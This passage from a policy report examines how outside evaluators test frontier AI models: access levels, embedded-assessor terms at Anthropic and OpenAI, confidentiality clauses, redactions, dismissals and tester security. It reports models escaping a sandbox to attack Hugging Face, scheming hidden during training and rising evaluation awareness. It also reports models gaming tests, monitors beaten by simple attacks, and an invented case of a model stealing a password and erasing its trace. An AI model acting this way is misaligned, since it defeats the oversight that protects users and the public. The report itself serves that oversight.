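The labels can still mislead because their meanings vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but none of the model's internals. A business that uses another company's model typically has this kind of access. A tester who asked for grey-box access in the January sense and got it in this one would receive those records but no log-probabilities. An agreement should therefore list what the tester will receive and use the label, if at all, as shorthand.

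### Levels of assurance

Readers of a test report want to know how far to trust its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the company's systems, processes and risks as a whole.

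Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as "the peak of current practices in AI" and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier systems. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something significant, so on this scale no outside assessor can do that today, however good its access.

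Extensive access to a model doesn't guarantee high assurance about a company. A team could have full access to one model's internals and never learn whether staff run other models without monitoring. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions to lapse when those conditions are no longer met, because a change to the model or its software can make a finding misleading within days.

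### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test in launch week would have come too late to prevent this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees. Apollo hoped to do this kind of evaluation itself, so it had something to gain, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

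Training creates problems that may not be visible in the final version. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe research by Apollo in which signs of scheming grew during training and could then disappear from view, because a model may stop writing that reasoning down or learn to phrase it innocently. They also cite measurements of how often OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation, which rose from 2% of cases early in one stage of training to more than 20% later. Someone who tests only the final version can't trace such a change to its cause, and a model that identifies a situation as a possible test may behave better than usual.

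Companies screen their training tasks, but Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't measured how well its screening works overall and that some problematic tasks got through before training. An outsider could check a random sample of tasks for loopholes, which would expose much less of the company's work than handing over the full set.

METR assesses whole companies because companies also use their own models internally. The danger of that use depends on which passwords an agent has, which websites it can reach and whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm. Testing the model in isolation covers none of these. Some models never go on sale, so a test triggered by a public launch would miss them.

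The final test is still necessary, because testers can't tell from checkpoints and internal monitors whether the safeguards on the released product work. But a company that offers only a test before launch gives outsiders no view of the months in which several of the 2026 incidents took place.

### Why companies set limits

Security is the most obvious reason to limit testers' access. Remote testers need login credentials, and anyone who stole them might be able to misuse a model that lacks safeguards or, with deep enough access, steal the model itself. METR, which evaluates models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had given access to a helpful-only version of an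 unreleased model.

Bringing testers into the office reduces this risk, because the company can issue the laptops, log what testers do and check what leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues see this as one of the main advantages of embedding testers, since the company can give them deeper access while keeping tighter control.

Giving testers more access also makes trade secrets harder to protect. Evaluators overhear conversations, and the experienced ones work with several competing companies. Tests can also leak secrets, since log-probabilities may let a tester work out a model's size and architecture. A partial remedy is a waiting period like the one in banking, where certain senior American examiners can't take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. An AI company could ask evaluators to accept a similar wait before joining a competitor.

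Protecting customers' data is another reason to limit what testers see. Internal messages and agent logs can mix safety evidence with personal information, so lawyers may have to review them before an outsider can. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can have narrow categories of information, including customer data, removed from METR's publications.

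Staff time is probably a constraint too. Engineers have to set up accounts, explain unfamiliar systems and answer questions, and live tests can trigger false alarms. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six. Their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

Companies may also fear embarrassment or legal trouble. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, so a company may hesitate to let outsiders document its weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because outside scrutiny that could never uncover anything awkward would be worthless. The other reasons mostly justify controlling how testers see sensitive material, and are much weaker grounds for never showing it.

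### The arrangements of late 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues define such access as letting evaluators see roughly what employees doing similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, can see.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares the five arrangements.

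| Arrangement | People and duration | Models | Records | Contact with employees | Further requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Internal tools and systems, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | The same standard | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks | The parity with Anthropic's staff serves as the yardstick, but the arrangement is voluntary |
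| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that monitors flagged | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | Apollo can ask to speak to more employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documentation | The published terms provide a point of contact but mention no staff interviews | OpenAI decides; Transluce can take disagreements to executives and a board committee |
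| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments, one agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records, for that run | OpenAI's general terms include discussions with the staff responsible | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | Material for monitoring and debugging training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings | Goodfire works within a scope agreed with OpenAI |

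The OpenAI projects address quite different questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task).

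METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in one very large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length and thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since the project's findings go first to the people training the models. Technically, though, it may come closest to the white-box testing that the January taxonomy described as untried on closed models.

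OpenAI therefore gives its assessors a high level of access, but each sees only a narrow set of material. METR's permission at Anthropic is broader and less clearly defined. Readers can know exactly what assessors examined when the scope is narrow, while a broad scope lets assessors follow up unexpected findings, as METR and Redwood did when they asked OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first.

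The rule for further requests may matter more than the initial list. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give evaluators whatever they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that they explain that reason to the evaluators. Transluce's agreement leaves the decision to OpenAI, but in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Because of that reporting, an unreasonable refusal would at least cause OpenAI some embarrassment.

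### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She considered those conversations important because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked. She added that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, which any real employee would have access to.

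OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

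Both descriptions can be true. Checkpoints and monitoring records from an unfinished model are sensitive, and few outsiders have ever had them. But Altman promised employee-like access, and the critics are right that testers have not received it. The clearest evidence comes from Transluce, a participant, which states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

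The lack of a settled standard explains some of the caution, but not the whole gap. "Employee-like" already implies a comparison with what employees get, and Anthropic had applied that standard a month earlier. OpenAI had also had time to think about terms. On 22 September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

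Its refusal to open Slack to assessors is easier to defend. Message channels mix safety discussions with strategy and personal matters, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such access is hard to limit. Giving assessors access only to the channels of the teams they are studying would be a reasonable compromise.

Anthropic's version has critics too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected in September that METR had too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Even with excellent access, six people can't examine everything at a company of Anthropic's size. The objection about authority applies to every arrangement in the table.

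OpenAI has promised to deepen access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### Turning access into evidence

Testers who have access can still fail to learn anything from it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point after Anthropic's announcement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

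Anthropic has full access to its models, yet its automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus". Charnock and colleagues report that the model showed a strong tendency to join in when researchers simulated the Hugging Face attack. An outside team running the same tests on the same checkpoint would presumably have missed the problem too.

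When METR and Redwood investigated the real attack, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. As a result, they couldn't check some of the explanations that the material suggested.

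So far, METR has produced most of the public results from this kind of access. In three weeks at Anthropic, it found the labelling flaw, a bug that left some helper agents unmonitored, and simple attacks that worked very reliably against the monitors. These findings are strong because they came from live tests that Anthropic could repeat after making fixes. The November estimate of Anthropic's research speed is much harder to check.

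OpenAI's new pilots are too recent to judge. Transluce's six-week pilot began only in December, and Apollo plans two reports from a project that will run into 2027. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it was unable to assess. If Apollo reports finding no subversion, readers will need those details to tell whether it had the means to look for it.

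## Agreeing what stays secret and what is published

An evaluator working in a company's office may learn things about an unreleased model that the public won't hear for months, or ever. Before the work starts, the company will normally ask for a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that limits what the evaluator may repeat. Its terms matter to the public as much as the evaluator's access does, because if the evaluator can't report any findings, only the company learns from them.

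### What each side needs to protect

METR holds confidential material from several rival companies, and the way it sorts that material is a good guide to what companies worry about. Its August security update (METR, 2026) lists four categories. The most sensitive covers trade secrets and business information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. The second covers the outputs of private models, hidden chains of thought, and the keys that give access to private models or to models without their usual safeguards. The third, unpublished results from public models, is less sensitive, and the fourth, published data, needs no secrecy.

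Internal incidents are in the same category as training secrets, although the public has the most reason to ask about them. Much of the bargaining over publication is about facts like these, which are relevant to safety but also awkward or valuable for the company.

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because malicious people could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. A working jailbreak is dangerous mainly until the company fixes it, so delaying publication may be enough. But a training method keeps its value until competitors discover it, which could take years. Customers' private data is an easier case, since a tester can nearly always describe a fault without quoting anyone's conversation.

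Testers need to be able to publish unfavorable results. Suppose ten teams test a model and two find something serious. If the company blocks those two reports, the public sees eight clean ones and doesn't know the others existed. All eight may be accurate, but readers can't tell how much to rely on them.

Testers also have secrets to protect, such as the questions in a private test. If a company stored those questions, they could end up in its training data and inflate the scores of later models. OpenAI offers its assessors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't keep what they send to the model.

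### The clauses OpenAI published in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published three passages, which it called illustrative, from its contracts with outside assessors. The first two refer to the assessor as "Supplier", while the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". The passages probably come from different contracts and so don't form a single set of rules.

The "Supplier" wording treats as confidential the terms of the agreement, the tester's own work product, and any information about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the tester receives or comes across during the work. A table of results that a tester produced with its own method is therefore confidential from the start. The tester is free to use information that was already public, that it already had, or that it rightfully got from someone else, but these exceptions don't cover what it discovers during the work.

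A separate clause lets the tester use its work for research, teaching and academic publication. The tester either keeps this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right, which suggests that under some agreements OpenAI owns the work. The use must be non-commercial and must not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. OpenAI must also approve any publication or disclosure in writing beforehand, so even a paper with nothing confidential in it needs approval.

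OpenAI says this review is meant to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds. The published passages also set no deadline for a reply and provide no route of appeal. On this wording, OpenAI could stop a report by not replying. "Disclosure" is also broader than publication. The third passage lets a tester comply with a law or court order, provided the tester tries to limit what is disclosed and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the three passages lets a tester warn a regulator on its own initiative.

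A model is a "Non-Public Model" if the public can't use it on the date the tester proposes to publish. Its outputs are confidential, along with any work the tester based on them. A tester can therefore sometimes avoid this restriction by waiting for the launch. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots", so an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model stays non-public after the finished product launches, and a tester would still need permission to publish results from either.

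Under the third passage, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information to the tester, except for trade secrets, which the tester must keep for as long as they remain trade secrets. A tester could disclose something learned in November 2025 from November 2027, by which time OpenAI would very probably have replaced the model. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes care to protect. A training method would easily qualify. It is less clear whether a safety result would qualify if it hints at how the company trained the model, and the passage doesn't specify who decides.

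The third passage is much more permissive than the first in one respect. It exempts findings from a model's public version when they appear in noncommercial research, even if OpenAI has not approved them. Two invited testers who found the same flaw in the same released product could therefore have different rights to talk about it.

In practice, OpenAI has approved detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. Answering a question on the forum LessWrong, Sato listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and thought such a review reasonable for a public report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That qualification matters more now that companies and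 governments present outside evaluation as a form of oversight. A company that has used a broad clause reasonably also may not do so when a finding is worse.

### The terms of late 2026

Anthropic's arrangement with METR formally gives the company much less control. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes noted that Anthropic can still require redactions, which the company describes as narrow. Anthropic gives its other evaluators more limited rights to publish. A redaction right is better for the public than a veto because the report still appears, and readers can ask about the gaps.

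In practice, the terms may be broader than "narrow" suggests. METR states at the top of its November review of Anthropic's risk report that the company had the right to redact "any non-public information" from it. Older terms may have applied, because METR's access for this work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. The related assessment of Anthropic's research speed, as published, omitted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms attached to each report are therefore a more reliable guide than the general announcement.

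OpenAI's November programme lets assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce gives the most detailed public account. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information.

A second, stricter restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, even though it has access to at least one. This removes an entire subject from the public report, rather than a passage as an ordinary redaction would. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping these results secret, since they could reveal how far ahead the company is and when it plans to launch a model. But the public also has an interest in them, because OpenAI may already be using such a model internally.

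Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't rely on what an OpenAI employee says in conversation until OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo finds independent proof. There is a good case for this rule, because employees misremember things and may describe a plan as if the company had carried it out. The rule also means that a published claim needn't rest on one identifiable person's remark.

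Under this rule, OpenAI can decline to confirm something awkward, and the proof may be in records outside Apollo's scope. A planner copying the rule should add a deadline for the company's answer and let the tester publish how many requests the company refused or ignored.

### Telling readers what is missing

Testers have partly remedied redactions by negotiating the right to tell readers about them. For the November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Transluce can report publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

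METR now puts a brief standard statement about redactions near the top of its reports and stakes its reputation on it. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR states for all four participating companies that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, has a similar sentence about OpenAI.

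In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed a conclusion, so that readers could see which parts they had to take on trust. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's redactions, including how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. A company has less incentive to call something a trade secret when a reviewer who has seen the full text will comment publicly on whether that was justified.

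Under Transluce's agreement, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns about redactions with the committee directly. OpenAI's managers therefore can't use a redaction to hide a finding from the people who oversee them.

### One finding under six sets of terms

An invented example shows how much the wording of the agreement matters. An outside tester gives an unreleased model a task that it can finish only with a password it has no permission to use. In 14 of 200 attempts (7 percent), the model takes the password from an employee's file and deletes the record of doing so. The company later releases an improved version, which does the same in 2 of 200 attempts (1 percent). Meanwhile, an engineer mentions to the tester that colleagues saw this behaviour in the spring and traced it to a change in how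 the company rewards the model during training.

The finding has four parts: the 7 percent rate, the 1 percent rate, the fact that staff already knew, and the cause. The table assumes that the tester wants to publish soon after the launch and that the company uses all its powers. The last row adds an uninvited tester for comparison.

| Terms | What the public could learn | What would probably stay hidden |
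|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Supplier" clauses (2025) | The 1 percent rate, if OpenAI approves in writing | Everything else, including the contract terms that caused the silence |
| OpenAI's "Researcher" clause (2025) | The 1 percent rate without approval; after two years, possibly the 7 percent rate and the staff's earlier knowledge | The cause, for as long as it is a trade secret |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's overall judgement, and whether it depends on redacted material | The cause, and any other details that Anthropic can redact |
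| Transluce at OpenAI | The 1 percent rate, and a statement that restrictions affected the conclusions | The 7 percent rate, which the board committee would see |
| Apollo at OpenAI | The staff's earlier knowledge, if OpenAI attests to it or training records prove it, subject to redaction; otherwise, the fact that Apollo could not assess the question | The engineer's remark, if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo finds no proof |
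| Uninvited tester, no contract | The 1 percent rate, as soon as the tester finds it | The other three parts, which the tester would never learn |

The 1 percent rate is the least alarming finding and the easiest to publish. A reader who saw only that number would think the fault was rare, and might not realise that the company had internally used a model with a much worse version of it. Under Transluce's terms, the report could leave that impression even if every sentence were accurate. Transluce could warn readers that the restrictions had affected its conclusions, but could not tell them that the hidden rate was seven times higher.

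An invited tester under the "Supplier" clauses could tell the public less than someone with a subscription could. But the company learns all four parts and can act on them, which may well prevent more harm than publishing an article would. A tester who accepts those terms should see the work as advice to the company and describe it that way.

### What the remedies cannot repair

The right to disclose redactions prevents silent editing and lets readers judge how far to discount a conclusion. It also makes heavy-handed redaction embarrassing for the company. Brinsa describes a case in which it mattered that an outsider had read the private text. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" in speeding up its research, although it also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public learned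 of that doubt because METR had read both versions.

Telling readers that evidence is missing doesn't let them check it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this problem is particularly serious for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra was one of the two METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay argues that companies don't yet make standard claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because training taught it to game the test. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement.

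The comparison with financial auditing supports Cotra's point. Shareholders accept an auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants broadly agree on how to read invoices. Evaluators of AI models agree less on how to interpret their evidence. If a team misinterprets secret evidence, outsiders are unlikely to notice, even if the team is honest about what it redacted. Confidential review is therefore more reliable for a narrow factual question, such as whether a monitor was running, than for a judgement about overall risk.

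These rights also don't help with anything a tester leaves out before the company sees a draft. An evaluator that needs access again next year may choose a milder word or drop a disputed paragraph. No redaction statement would record this, and there is usually no way to tell whether it has happened. METR showed even the post about its own security to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response. METR disclosed this, and the changes may have been improvements, but the example shows how routine such consultation has become.

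The board committee can hold managers to account, but it doesn't replace publication. In the invented example, its members can question executives about the hidden 7 percent. The committee belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI, however, and Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to act on what it reads or to tell a regulator. A company that used a similar model would learn nothing from the committee's review.

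Some of these gaps could be smaller without exposing secrets. A tester could ask to publish a range when the company objects to an exact figure, and ask for an expiry date on each redaction. It could also label each gap with the type of information removed, such as "training method" or "customer data". The company could let a second evaluator read the unredacted evidence behind the most important conclusions. That wouldn't satisfy Cotra, but the second evaluator might catch an error in the first team's reasoning.

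### The OpenAI dismissals

Secrecy rules also affect the employees testers talk to. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's separate investigation.

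OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information. The company gave no specific reasons for the dismissals and did not publicly link them to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. It denied that they were about "safety concerns or speaking out", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

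The researchers give a different account, and each describes a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

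In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported concerns about how well anyone could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

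The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons it can't discuss without exposing private information, and the researchers can't easily prove that they followed rules the public hasn't seen. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the researchers' worst fears did not come true. Still, employees who have read about Korbak will think carefully before answering a METR investigator's questions.

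Companies and testers can reduce this danger by putting the rules for conversations in writing. If a company expects candour but leaves the limits unclear, its employees bear the risk. The rules should name the people who may speak to the tester, the subjects they may discuss and the channel they should use. They should also protect employees who follow them in good faith, and name someone staff can ask when the rules don't clearly cover a question. OpenAI's list of pre-approved contacts for Apollo is restrictive, but the employees on it at least know that they may talk.

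### When the tester is the weak point

Companies also have reason to worry about testers' security. METR had two incidents in 2026. They did limited damage, and METR's account of them is detailed enough to be useful to other testers.

The first incident began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents to reveal its key to a company's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits.

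METR didn't notice at first because its evaluations regularly use huge amounts of computing and produce odd error messages. The model developer had also donated the credits, so no bill arrived and the key had no spending limit. Once METR found the source, it revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed keys and told the company. It has since tightened its rules on using personal devices and servers, and added spending alerts where it can.

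The May incident cost less but came closer to the material that non-disclosure agreements protect. After a tip-off, METR saw attackers using AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems. The attackers also tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database of test transcripts, and a bug in the tool could give outsiders access to unpublished results. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive model outputs by mistake.

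An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which took the tool offline and paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. The outcome depended partly on luck, because METR had shut the tool down when it first learned of the attacks, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug.

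METR already had a security certification and barriers around its most sensitive information. The misfiled data got past those barriers without anyone breaking in, so a contractual promise of "strict confidence" would not have prevented the leak. METR has since separated its public and internal systems, hired a security lead and paid its security consultants to red team it.

A company choosing a tester can usefully ask where the tester will store transcripts, who can open them, whether each key has a spending limit, and how soon the tester will report a breach. Transluce's staff will avoid some of these problems by working on OpenAI's devices. A small university group may not be able to meet the same standard for an unreleased model, but it could safely do a lot of testing on a public one.

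## Keeping testers independent

A tester with good access and a fair contract can still be too close to the company it is testing. To judge this, a planner can ask who owns the tester, who pays it, where its staff have worked or hope to work, who chooses the method, who controls the text of the report, and whether the tester needs the company's permission to test again.

### How ties can change an honest result

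These ties can bias results without anyone lying, because testing involves many judgement calls. Suppose a tester gives a model 500 tasks to find out how often it deceives its user. In 12 transcripts the model plainly lies. In another 30 it leaves out something important, which could be deception or a careless summary. The tester could honestly report a rate of 2.4 percent, 8.4 percent or anything in between.

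An owner could affect that number without discussing it, by giving the team two weeks instead of six, leaving no time to reread the 30 doubtful transcripts. A fee can have an effect even if the company pays it whatever the result, because the tester would like another contract and "careless summary" is a defensible interpretation. Former employees of the company may know a technical reason why the model leaves things out, and find it more convincing than an outsider would. They may also be right, which is one reason testers hire them.

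The company can also influence the result by supplying the tasks or watching the test. Tasks it supplies will probably cover the problems its staff have already thought of. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a tester's independence or results are hard to trust when the tester lacks privacy. Even with good intentions, a company that reads the prompts as they arrive could fix a weakness before the tester has finished measuring it.

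One safeguard is to settle the scoring rules first. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes a paid assessment in which the team locks its clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before it reviews any of the system's outputs. In the example, writing a rule on omissions in advance would decide most of the 30 doubtful cases. The school lets applicants correct facts but not control the ratings. Even accurate corrections can bias a report, because a company will point out mistakes that make it look bad but has little reason to mention those that make it look good.

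The hope of future access is the hardest tie to check, but METR has been unusually frank about its effects. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this had influenced the exercise. It let any company withdraw silently partway through, so if one of the four had done so, readers might never have learned that it took part. METR also set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each choice is defensible on its own, but together they favour the companies.

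### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 turns some of these questions into requirements. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and it runs to about 19 pages, including a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of its clauses in order to attack them, and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes another. Its requirements on independence include these:

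- **2.2:** The company whose system is under test did not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **2.3:** The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy covering its independent evaluations, and follows it.
- **2.4:** The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- **2.4(3):** The disclosures include any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
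- **2.4(5):** The evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company, or a direct competitor, at the same time.

Of these, only 2.2 prohibits a relationship. An evaluator with a serious conflict of interest can satisfy 2.4 by declaring it, which leaves readers to decide how much it matters. This is reasonable for a minimum standard in a small field, where strict bans might disqualify most of the people who can do the work. It also means a report can comply with AEF-1 even if its evaluators aren't especially independent.

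### The Forum's letter of September 2026

After several chief executives called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter setting out what would make such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

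1. Companies should rely on meaningfully independent evaluators, which keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts. An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
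3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Any redaction process should be time-limited and protect only specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can rely on even after a critical report.
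5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including to physical spaces and candid one-to-one conversations, with exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

The first condition still allows a company to pay for its own evaluation, but it is stricter than requirement 2.2 about other business between the company and the evaluator. That could matter for large firms such as Accenture, which is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic states that its evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially. A consultancy with clients in many industries may easily meet both tests, but readers would still want to know what else it sells to Anthropic or buys from it.

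The fourth condition's promise of continued funding is hard to write into a company contract. A company that disliked a report could let the agreement expire and say its needs had changed. An evaluator needs funding from another source to be protected against this.

The AI Evaluator Forum lists three early adopters of AEF-1: Transluce, for its mental health evaluation; METR, for its Frontier Risk Report; and SecureBio, in its published principles. Transluce also wrote its conflict policy to meet requirement 2.3. All three are evaluators, and METR staff had contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Their adoption shows that evaluators can work with AEF-1, but not that its requirements are demanding.

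### Bak-Coleman's critique

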